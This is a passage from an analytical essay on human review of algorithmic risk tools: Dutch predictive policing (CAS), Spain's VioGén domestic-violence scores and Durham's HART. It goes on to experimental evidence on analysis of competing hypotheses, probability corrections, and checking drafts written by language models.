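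The intelligence officers then tried to find out why a square turned red. The data scientists who had built CAS gave them a list of the model's variables, but couldn't tell them which ones had produced a particular prediction. So the officers looked for causes in the police reports, where they found what may have been a systematic error. CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. If a home is burgled while the family is out from 8:00 to 18:00, the report gives the whole period as the time of the burglary, and the officers concluded that CAS counted only the start of that period.

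When reviewers suggested a different calculation, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". An intelligence officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in places where cars weren't allowed, and a data scientist answered that the location really was a parking area. Reviewers can correct a single prediction by overriding it, but only the developers can correct the model, and here they didn't act on the reviewers' feedback.

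The intelligence officers had more success with the police managers, who wanted short, concrete advice. The officers cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations, and added details such as poor locks or the name of a likely suspect.

In the end they largely stopped using the forecasts. They had the local IT desk build an Excel-based tool for sorting police reports, which could show past patterns but made no predictions. They based their advice on this tool and their own judgement, and sometimes checked afterwards whether the CAS forecasts matched. Managers received the advice on a single slide that gave no source, and usually followed it. The head of the intelligence department told his staff to keep the choice of tools away from management.

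The managers never noticed the change, and they gave the algorithm much of the credit when burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year and the station won a national award. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, an ethnographic study of the same new role, likewise reports that police officers became more convinced that algorithmic decisions were objective while following largely subjective advice.

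The reviewers overrode nearly all of the software's output, which is the opposite of automation bias, and the people who relied on them didn't know they had done so. Nobody compared the reviewers' advice with the forecasts. It may have been better, because the reviewers had suspects' names and fresh reports that CAS lacked, or worse, as the analysts' maps were in the trials by Mohler and colleagues. The study covers one station, but intelligence officers from across the country also agreed at their meetings that they needed to replace the predictions.

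Dutch police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025. The justice minister told parliament in written answers that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). Fixing its shortcomings would have taken more effort than it was worth. If other stations also replaced the forecasts without telling anyone, crime figures from the CAS years could not show whether the forecasts worked.

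The minister also assured parliament that officers always used human judgement before acting on a forecast. At the station in the study, human judgement probably played a larger role than the minister realised.

### Risk scores for victims in Spain

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a current or former partner will suffer more of it. The New York Times investigated the system in 2024, and The Star republished the article. A police officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether the violence has escalated in the past six months. The software weights the answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. A woman at the lowest levels gets little more than follow-up calls, while police may guard a woman at the highest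 around the clock.

Officers can change the level the software assigns. Under earlier versions of the protocol, they could raise it if they knew of a danger that the questions didn't cover, but they couldn't lower it. Officials told the Times that officers accept the software's level about 95% of the time. That figure appears to date from 2014, and the ministry has revised the protocol several times since then, so it may not describe officers today.

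In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they told the Times that the police never interviewed them. An officer who had carefully reviewed the completed form would have had little reason to raise the score, because the form did not include what the neighbours and school staff knew.

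A judge can act as a second check only by looking beyond the score. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state over its failure to assess the risk properly.

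According to the ministry's figures, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The true rates may be higher, since some women don't report a second attack. The Times also found, in reports by a Spanish judicial agency, the scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Of these women, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) repeats this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed after any VioGén assessment, and the ministry has not released all their scores.

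Of the 98 killings, 55 were of women at the two lowest risk levels, who received the least protection, but those levels also made up 83% of all active cases. Women at the higher levels made up about 17% of cases and 44% of the killings. They were therefore nearly four times as likely to be killed, even though they had more protection, which suggests that the score does help identify women in greater danger. The comparison is a rough estimate because the killings come from reports published between 2010 and 2022, while the case numbers are from 2024.

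The ministry objects that in some cases the killing happened more than a year after the first assessment, or the killer was a different partner. It also points out that only about 0.03% of the women who reported violence were killed. Because of this base-rate problem, no reviewer could pick out the one woman in 3,300 with much confidence.

In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer rate a woman as at no risk, and officers must enter more information about her. Officers may still overrule the score when the evidence warrants it. The new software had been running since October 2024, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), and the matching police protocol took effect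 in mid-2025.

The protocol, set out in Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), also lists cases that need specific measures because they are especially likely to end in another attack. One example is a man who keeps attacking women after others have reported him. Rules like this work as overrides written in advance, so they don't depend on a busy officer noticing the danger and being willing to contradict the software.

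### What a 95% acceptance rate can mean

Sanz Gallardo treats the 95% as a sign that the score has become the real decision, because officers see it first, it affects how they interpret the woman's account, and it comes with a preset list of protective measures. This is plausible and fits the experiments on automation bias. But her paper is a legal analysis that didn't test the officers, and the 95% could have other explanations.

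The simplest, as with the Durham officers who often followed HART, is that a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate tool.

Officers also influence the score before they see it. Whether a man shows "controlling behaviours" is partly a matter of opinion, and an officer who senses danger may answer yes to borderline questions. The score then already reflects much of her judgement, so she has no reason to change it afterwards.

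Officers could only raise scores, which would also have increased the acceptance rate. An officer who thought a score was too high had to leave it unchanged, and the statistics counted that as agreement.

Heavy workloads are a less comforting explanation. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer with that many cases may accept a score without forming an opinion of it. But a lower acceptance rate wouldn't necessarily be better. PRECOBS operators rejected between a fifth and half of their alerts, and nobody has shown that those rejections were correct.

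### Custody officers and HART in Durham

Durham is the only one of the four places where researchers directly compared the reviewers' predictions with the tool's. HART predicted whether a person would probably commit a serious offence (high risk), a less serious offence (moderate risk) or no offence (low risk) within two years. The forecast helped custody officers decide whether to offer someone a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution, but the officers made the final decision. Marion Oswald and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that officers also had to record their own forecast whenever they used the tool.

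Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports the preliminary results for people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART's forecasts were right 53.8% of the time and the officers' forecasts 52.2%.

Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* calls HART's accuracy in use no better than flipping a coin. This is a little unfair, because HART sorted people into three groups, and random guessing would be right only a third of the time. But always choosing the most common group would beat random guessing and may not have been far behind HART. HART was also less accurate in use than in an earlier test on custody records from 2013, where its accuracy was 62.8%.

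HART looks better than the officers on other measures. Of the people who came back into custody for a serious offence, HART had reportedly rated 89.8% as high risk, while the officers had rated 81.2% as high risk. Its low-risk forecasts were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the officers' forecasts.

These gains may reflect caution more than skill. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* explains that HART's designers treated a wrong forecast of low risk as the worst mistake. Like a lower threshold, this catches more serious offenders and makes the remaining low-risk forecasts safer, but it also wrongly rates more people as high risk, who may then lose their chance of rehabilitation. To compare the tool fairly with the officers, we would need to know how many people each wrongly rated as high risk.

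The overall figures also don't show whether officers could have improved on HART by overriding it. In 1,000 cases, HART would be right in 538 and the officers in 522. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right in 560 cases if both were right in 500, and in 660 if both were right in only 400. Durham's records could show how often only one of the two was right, provided that the officers wrote down their forecasts before they saw HART's.

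Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because keeping the model up to date and meeting legal and ethical requirements took too many resources. The Dutch police gave a similar reason for dropping CAS. In both cases, the benefit was too small or unclear to justify the resources needed to run the tool properly.

### What reviewers may change

A rule that lets officers raise a score but not lower it makes sense where a missed danger could lead to a death, but it also uses up police capacity quickly. In 2024 Spain had about 92,000 active cases, with roughly 76,000 at the two lowest risk levels. If officers moved just 5% of those up to medium, about 3,800 more women would need the stronger measures, nearly a quarter more than before. Unless the police also got more staff, each woman at the higher levels would get less attention.

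Upward overrides don't always make risk classifications more accurate either. Thomas Cohen and colleagues studied US federal probation officers in 2016 and found that the officers overrode about a tenth of risk classifications, nearly always upwards and especially for sex offenders. The people they moved up were rearrested at about the rate their original classification implied. Closer supervision may have prevented some offences, but the officers seem to have based their overrides more on the seriousness of the past crime than on the risk of another.

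Letting reviewers lower scores as well as raise them can free up resources for more urgent cases, but some of their mistakes will leave people unprotected. A sensible compromise is to let one officer raise a score alone but require a second officer's agreement to lower it. The second officer should judge the case before hearing the first officer's opinion, and preferably before seeing the score. Otherwise the second opinion may add as little as the judge's did in Escarraman's case.

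If police must give written reasons only when they override a prediction, accepting it becomes easier, which can discourage good overrides. An agency could avoid this by also asking for a one-line reason in a random sample of accepted cases. Developers can also use the reasons to improve the model. If half of all rejected burglary alerts concern basements, for example, they should change the model to account for basements.

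The best field evidence that people can catch a tool's errors comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for the family. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that a technical fault had made some of these scores wrong for a time. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could see the caller's allegations and the family's records for themselves, whereas the Spanish police had never collected some of the evidence they needed.

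Reviewers also need to find out what happened afterwards, including in cases where there was no further violence. VioGén's central administrators collect reports on killings. If officers heard only about those, they would learn to raise nearly every score, because they would never hear about the many women rated low-risk who were not attacked again.

### Measuring whether overrides help

To judge its overrides, a department needs to record the tool's output, the reviewer's earlier judgement, the final decision, the reason for it, what happened next and every change to the settings. None of the four systems has a full published set of figures like this.

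Even complete records can mislead, because a decision can change the outcome, as when patrols deter burglars. If an officer raises a woman's risk score, the police protect her, and nobody attacks her, the protection may have prevented an attack or may have been unnecessary.

A department could again withhold some patrols at random, this time for burglary alerts. Suppose operators reject 60 alerts and approve 140, and the department sends no extra patrols to 40 of the approved areas, chosen at random. Burglars strike again in 12 of the 60 rejected areas (20%) and in 16 of the 40 approved areas without extra patrols (40%). Neither group had extra patrols, so the difference comes from the operators' choices, which suggests they know which alerts to reject. With so few cases, though, the 20-point gap could be off by about 18 percentage points either way, so the department would want to run the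 test for longer.

Researchers can't ethically withhold protection from women in danger to run an experiment, but if cases go to whichever officer is on duty, they can compare the results of officers who override often and officers who rarely do. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared judges in this way in a 2023 study of bail decisions in the United States. When judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that it lacked.

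If police officers differ as much as these judges do, a department-wide average won't show the most useful result, which is who the best reviewers are. The department could assign doubtful cases to those officers and study what information they use.

Overrides can make decisions more or less fair. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges were more likely to override a lenient bail recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have sent Black children's cases for investigation more often than white children's, with a gap of 20%, but that staff reduced the gap to 9%.

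Comparing how often officers override scores for different groups is a start, but the questionnaire may work less well for some groups. The Times wrote about some women who held back information because they were afraid, and it lists immigration status among the reasons women do this. Spain's interior ministry could check whether immigrant women whom officers leave at low risk suffer more repeat attacks than other women at that level. If they do, officers are missing danger in immigrant women's cases, even if they raise both groups' scores equally often.

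## Structured analytic techniques and what tests of them found

An override helps only if the analyst's judgement on that case is better than the tool's prediction. Intelligence agencies have spent two decades trying to improve analysts' judgement with structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step methods meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. In a key assumptions check, for example, analysts list the assumptions behind their conclusion and ask what would change if each were wrong. In red-teaming, colleagues argue the adversary's side.

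Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the scoring method introduced earlier, more often than most of these techniques. An analyst could use it to check a tool's output. If software labels a ship as a warship, the hypotheses might be that it is a warship, a ferry or a decoy.

### How the techniques became standard

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to reduce confirmation bias, because he thought analysts tended to settle on the first explanation that seemed good enough. A 1989 study by Martin Tolcott and colleagues gave this view some support. They asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts which of three routes an enemy would take, then gave them three batches of reports that supported the two most likely routes equally. Pairs tended to become more confident in their initial choice, whichever route it was. They usually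 recognised when reports contradicted that choice, but gave those reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as deception.

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the technique (ACH) "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial questions, where analysts may want to leave an audit trail. The word "proven" overstated the evidence. Five years after the book came out in 1999, researchers reviewing the evidence found only one experiment on whether ACH worked. In that experiment, ACH helped analysts with one problem but not with another.

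The techniques were largely optional until the failures over September 11 and Iraq. In 2004, Congress required US agencies to test their conclusions with alternative analysis, and under a 2007 directive, analysts had to use structured techniques routinely. Britain and other allies made similar changes. A handbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson describes dozens of techniques.

RAND found that US agencies strongly promoted structured analytic techniques but had made little effort to find out whether they improved analysis. It proposed regular reviews of finished reports to see how often analysts used each technique and which ones helped. The US government's own primer says that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but it cites no evidence for this, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

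### ACH step by step

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether an army near a border is preparing an attack or holding an exercise. ACH has eight steps.

1. List the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and, if possible, cover every possibility.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Go along each row and rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
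4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. New boots for the soldiers would fit an attack and an exercise equally well.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
6. Check whether the result would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
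8. List future events that would support or undermine them.

The ratings in this matrix come from an example by Mandel and colleagues, and the events are invented.

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Field hospitals near the border | 2 | 0 |
| Blood supplies moved forward | 2 | 0 |
| Officers' leave cancelled | 2 | 1 |
| Crews loading live ammunition | 2 | 0 |
| Defence minister on holiday abroad | −2 | −1 |
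| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

The exercise hypothesis ranks first, although four of the five reports strongly fit an attack and only one fits an exercise. The reports about field hospitals, blood, leave and ammunition don't affect the result. If the minister came home, both totals would be zero and the hypotheses would tie.

Heuer had analysts work along the rows so that they would compare each report with every hypothesis before moving on, and couldn't simply build a case for their favourite. Counting only the negative ratings reflects Karl Popper's argument that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Mandel and colleagues reply that intelligence hypotheses are rarely universal claims like this, and that one contrary report seldom refutes them. For example, the minister's holiday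 makes an attack less likely, but the minister may have gone abroad to give that impression.

### How the scoring departs from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. For two hypotheses, it says:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is an attack ÷ chance of it if there is an exercise)

With several independent pieces of evidence, the analyst multiplies by one such ratio for each. To do this with the matrix, she has to turn its ratings into chances. One reasonable choice is that 2 means a 90% chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, 1 means 70%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 30% and −2 means 10%. The chance of all five reports is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.066, if an attack is coming. If it is an exercise, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.026. The evidence favours an attack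 by 2.5 to 1. An analyst who was undecided before seeing it should now think an attack 71% likely, yet ACH ranks the exercise first.

ACH also has no step for the base rate. Exercises are much more common than attacks. If an exercise were five times as likely as an attack before the reports came in, it would still be twice as likely after all five. ACH's answer would then be right, but only by luck, because the matrix didn't include how common exercises are.

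This gap matters for an analyst who reviews alerts. In an ACH matrix, an alert from the airport software described earlier is highly consistent with the traveller being a courier and highly inconsistent with being innocent, so "courier" scores 0 and "innocent" scores −2. ACH therefore ranks "courier" first for every alert, although about 99% of the flagged travellers are innocent.

Another risk is counting the same evidence twice. If the analyst enters the software's score in one row and the booking record it is based on in another, the booking record counts twice. ACH has no safeguard against this. In a 2020 experiment, Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin found that ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate evidence, and that making the overlap more obvious increased this tendency.

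### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Departing from Bayes' rule wouldn't matter much if ACH still helped people reach better answers. Mandel and colleagues tested whether it did with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, learned ACH in a half-day course and then used it. The others took the course after the experiment.

The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts had 12 clues, such as the man's age, languages and clothing, and knew how common each trait was in each tribe. For example, the man was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The researchers said the man had taken a truth serum, so that the analysts wouldn't worry about him lying.

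According to Bayes' rule, the man had a 46% chance of being Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. The researchers measured each analyst's error as the average gap between her four estimates and these probabilities.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
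| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The ACH group's average error was larger, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the difference is real, a randomly chosen ACH user would do worse than a randomly chosen non-user about 62% of the time. The differences in the sums and the rankings could also be due to chance. The only clear effect is in the last row, where ACH users were far better at telling which clues did most to improve the chance of naming the right tribe.

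This didn't help them find the answer. Among analysts without ACH, those who rated the clues well also tended to make smaller errors, but ACH users showed almost no such link. Mandel and colleagues hadn't expected this and say others should try to reproduce it. They suspect that ACH users learn what each clue is worth, then lose that information when they add up the scores.

The tribes' percentages suggest they are right. If an analyst gives −2 to anything true of only 10% of a tribe and −1 to anything true of 25%, all four tribes score −7. The tribes' sizes also matter, because someone who combined the 12 clues perfectly but ignored the sizes would narrowly choose the Acanda, the least likely of the four.

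### What the analysts wrote down

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the same 50 analysts' written work. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 analysts who did not use ACH. Twenty ACH users had ties between tribes, compared with three of the 16 analysts in the other group who gave conclusions about all four tribes. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 analysts in the other group who picked one.

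Most of the ACH group didn't follow the method, which counts only the inconsistent evidence. Only five did that, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The 19 were probably right to, but the experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training, not the method in Heuer's book. Britain's defence ministry also departs from the book. Its handbook tells analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and then add up all the scores, which is closer to Bayes' rule than Heuer's version is.

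ACH made analysts more thorough. Twenty-three ACH users considered all 12 clues, compared with 17 analysts who did not use it. Fifteen ACH users checked whether their conclusion would still hold if their assumptions changed, compared with only one of the others.

The experiment has other limits. The analysts had worked in intelligence for 14 months on average, and a few veterans probably raised that figure, so more experienced analysts might do better with ACH. The comparison group also had some help. Its instructions were to consider how likely every tribe was, name the most telling clues and explain why the other tribes were less likely, which is much of what ACH advises. Sixteen of its members drew a matrix unprompted. So the experiment suggests that a half-day course in ACH did no better than a short reminder.

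The correct probabilities are also open to dispute. Mandel and colleagues calculated them as if the clues were independent within each tribe, but the task didn't state this. Young people may be less likely to have jobs, for example, so being young and being unemployed would partly be the same clue. The researchers acknowledge this but found no sign that the analysts had thought about it. The sums of 1.77 and 1.54 are wrong in any case, because the man belonged to exactly one tribe and the probabilities should add up to 1.

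Real intelligence is much messier than 12 exact percentages. Heuer designed the matrix partly to help analysts keep track of more reports than they could hold in their heads, which isn't a problem for an analyst with all 12 clues in front of her. This weakens Mandel and colleagues' argument that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a hard one.

### Whether ACH reduces confirmation bias

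*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004; republished in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author) tested whether ACH achieves its original purpose, using a larger set of evidence. The 24 volunteers worked for a research company, and half had been intelligence analysts. They had to explain the 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the gunpowder too hard, a spark of static electricity, and a bomb planted by the gun captain. The volunteers read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and rated their confidence in each explanation after every round.

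If people are unbiased, their confidence in an explanation shouldn't affect how strongly they think the next round of evidence supports it. Among volunteers with no experience of analysis, the correlation between confidence and the perceived support from new evidence was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. For the former analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. ACH seemed to help the novices but not the former analysts, who had less bias to begin with.

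The result for novices is the best evidence in ACH's favour, but it comes from seven people who used ACH and five who didn't. The researchers counted each person nine times in the statistical test, which makes the result look more certain than it is. ACH also didn't make people more willing to give up their first choice. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that, in their judgment, static electricity was the most likely cause by the end, but on average both groups still favoured the ramming.

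In 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, using a case adapted from real intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias, or on how many gave undue weight to information because of when they saw it. The sample was 7 British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students from King's College London, according to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024). With so few people, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

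In 2020, Enide Maegherman and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with 191 law students, who read about a suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. Students with and without ACH training both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the ACH matrix.

In the first of two related studies that Mandeep Dhami and colleagues reported in 2024, 161 university staff and students compared hypotheses using ACH's matrix, which puts hypotheses in columns, a version that puts them in rows, or plain text. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were least likely to rely only on supporting evidence, perhaps because it is easier to read all the evidence on one hypothesis across a row than down a column.

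The second study tested whether analysts have the bias at all. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 41 weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, 12 relied only on supporting evidence, and 9 relied only on contrary evidence, as Heuer recommended. Nearly all of those who weighed both changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, as they should have, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did.

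This is encouraging, but the Dutch participants had no favourite explanation to defend, and the researchers had already marked each item as consistent or inconsistent. The Army analysts in 1989 had committed themselves to an answer before they saw the reports. An analyst who has just seen a tool's answer probably falls between these two groups.

### ACH with unreliable informants

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, made the evidence more like real intelligence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. In one case, a background check found it "likely" that the suspect was a street artist and an informant of unknown reliability agreed, but a completely reliable informant said he was a gang member.

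The participants had already said what probability they gave each of these descriptions, so the researchers could compare each person's conclusion with what that person's own numbers implied. If someone took "likely" to mean 75% and thought the two informants were right 55% and 95% of the time, those numbers implied an 84% chance that the suspect was a gang member.

ACH users did no better on any measure. Both groups were far too cautious. After the researchers corrected for answers that didn't add up to one, participants' probabilities were on average 13 percentage points away from 50%, whereas their own estimates implied probabilities 33 points away. Some cases were the same puzzle with the two labels swapped, so a consistent person would give matching answers. The average gap between answers to the two versions was 22 points for ACH users and 18 for the others, a borderline difference.

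The ACH scores were also affected by evidence that should have had no effect. Evidence that a participant had rated as no better than a coin toss moved the scores about a third as much as perfect evidence did. Participants seem to have reacted to what an informant said and paid too little attention to whether he was likely to know. An analyst could make the same mistake by treating the label "warship" on her screen as evidence even when the software's confidence is near 50%.

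These participants weren't analysts, and they had learned ACH from a single slide and some instructions along the way. The researchers also couldn't measure accuracy, because the cases had no correct answers.

The notes on Hypothesis quote a review of these experiments, co-written by Mandel: "no study has demonstrated that ACH has an overall positive effect". The reader who wrote the notes suggests that Heuer's warnings may have become so familiar that analysts now show less confirmation bias even without ACH, which would leave it little to correct. None of the experiments can rule this out, because they all took place after Heuer's ideas had spread.

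Mandel also took part in several of the experiments that provide the strongest evidence against ACH, so it matters that Whitesmith and Maegherman, who worked separately, found no benefit either. Together, the experiments make a large improvement from brief ACH training unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one, or a larger one for analysts who use ACH for years.

### More steps, more noise

In 2018, Welton Chang and three colleagues, again including Mandel, criticised structured techniques in general. They argued that most biases have an opposite, so a technique that counters one can cause the other. For instance, ACH users who look only for contrary evidence could become too ready to reject a correct explanation.

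Their other argument is about noise, meaning random differences between judgements of the same evidence. An analyst who breaks a judgement into small steps has to make a judgement call at every step, and each call can vary, even though the process looks objective.

For example, three analysts agree that five reports count slightly against an exercise and that three reports count more strongly against an attack. They all give the exercise five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. But they disagree about when to use −2. The first gives the attack three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and concludes that an exercise is more likely. The second gives two ratings of −2 and one of −1, and has a tie. The third gives three ratings of −1 and concludes that an attack is more likely. (Mandel and colleagues describe the same case, but with the first and third conclusions the wrong way round.)

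The experiments offer some support for this argument. Only one of the 25 British ACH users applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence.

### The case for a visible record

Defenders of the techniques reply that accuracy isn't the main point. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, describes them as tools for thinking that are valuable because they make reasoning clear and open to challenge. A commander who sees the assumptions, the evidence and the rejected alternatives can judge how solid an assessment is, which she can't do if an expert only tells her a persuasive story. A written record also lets colleagues find out later where an assessment went wrong.

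This is a good argument for writing down the reasoning, including in human-in-the-loop work. If the border analyst's log showed which records she had compared, a reviewer could tell whether she had approved carefully or just clicked. But the record has to match the reasoning. Nine of the 25 ACH users in the tribe experiment reached a conclusion that didn't match their own final matrix, so a commander who read the matrix would have misunderstood what they concluded. The other group's conclusions followed from their notes in all 16 cases that Dhami and colleagues could assess. Still, a matrix lets a supervisor notice such a mismatch and ask about it, which might not be possible without one.

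Gustafson also suggests that rigorous use of the techniques may explain why American and British analysts predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when the French, German and Ukrainian governments doubted it. The techniques may have helped, but the Americans and British may also have had better sources. He suggests that a lack of structure may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021. To test either idea, someone would have to find out which analysts used the techniques and compare their forecasts with those of colleagues who didn't.

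Mandel and colleagues tested how well analysts ranked hypotheses, as well as the probabilities they assigned, and found no significant difference in the rankings between those who used ACH and those who did not. Only one of the 25 ACH users put the four tribes in the right order. The ranking test addresses an objection from some defenders, who say that ACH is only meant to rank hypotheses and that testing it on exact probabilities is therefore unfair.

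A sensible compromise would be to keep the matrix, which seems to make analysts more thorough, but replace the scoring. The analyst would start from the base rate, estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, and count evidence both for and against each one. None of the experiments above tested this combination. The same changes would be worth making when a language model fills in the matrix, since Heuer's scoring rule has the same flaws whether a person or a model applies it.

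### Adjusting and averaging the probabilities

Agencies can also leave analysts' reasoning alone and correct their numerical estimates afterwards. Mandel and colleagues tried two such corrections on the estimates from the tribe experiment.

The first makes the probabilities add up to one. If an analyst gives the four tribes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 1.2. Subtracting a quarter of the excess, 0.05, from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, the closest numbers to the analyst's own that sum to one. If this would make a probability negative, it is set to zero and the rest of the excess is subtracted from the others. Dividing each number by the total, 1.2, is simpler and worked slightly better in this experiment.

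The second correction is to average several analysts' adjusted probabilities, so that one person's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate. Across all 50 analysts, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15 after adjustment and to 0.09 after averaging, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging just three people's probabilities gave most of the benefit of averaging.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same corrections also worked when Mandel and colleagues applied them to probabilities that a computer had generated at random. The last figure for random answers below follows because each tribe's probability, averaged over enough random answers, is about 25%.

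| Average error | Analysts | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted to sum to one | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted and averaged | 0.09 | about 0.14 |

Adjustment reduces the error of random answers by nearly 60%, almost as much as it does for the analysts' answers. Most of the reduction therefore comes from removing impossible totals and extreme numbers, and would occur even if the analysts knew nothing. The table also shows that a typical individual analyst's error after adjustment was 0.15, slightly worse than if she had written 25% for every tribe.

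The psychologist Jon Baron checked this another way, by shuffling each analyst's four probabilities among the tribes. The average error rose only from 0.13 to 0.16, so the analysts' numbers contained very little information about which tribe was which.

The analysts did have some knowledge to combine, though. Their averaged answers scored much better than averaged random answers, at 0.09 against 0.14 (lower is better). Larger groups' averages also came closer to the correct ranking of the tribes, while averaging random answers didn't improve their ranking.

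ACH may even reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgements. In the 2020 experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 147 Canadians judged probabilities before and after using ACH. Their averaged judgements were more accurate before they used it, and the gap grew with the size of the group. One possible reason is that a shared scoring rule pushes everyone's errors in the same direction, and averaging only cancels errors that differ.

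Both corrections are easy enough for an agency to try. A reporting form could show the analyst that her probabilities add up to 1.2 and let her fix them. Two colleagues could write down their own numbers before they see hers. But making the probabilities sum to one is only safe if the list of hypotheses is complete. If the captive came from a fifth tribe that nobody had listed, making the other four sum to one would hide the omission.

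At least one study has tested averaging on real intelligence questions. In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared ordinary US intelligence reports with a classified prediction market, which pooled many analysts' forecasts and showed them the combined result. The market was substantially more accurate. But most reports express likelihood in words, so the researchers had to ask readers what probabilities the reports implied, and some of the apparent errors may have come from readers misinterpreting the reports.

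## Checking analysis that a machine has written

Structured techniques help an analyst examine her own reasoning. When a language model writes the first draft, she has to check an argument she didn't make, based on reports she may not have read.

### Why a draft is harder to check than a score

A burglary score is a single number, and a police department can compare hundreds of these scores with what happened. A two-page machine-written draft might contain 60 claims about dates, places, people and motives. Its conclusion may be right even if ten of the claims are wrong, so an analyst cannot mark the whole draft as right or wrong.

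Language models also produce made-up facts. They write by predicting which words are likely to come next, so a date or report number can be plausible without being real. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual tests make the problem worse, because they give a model points for a lucky guess and none for answering "I don't know".

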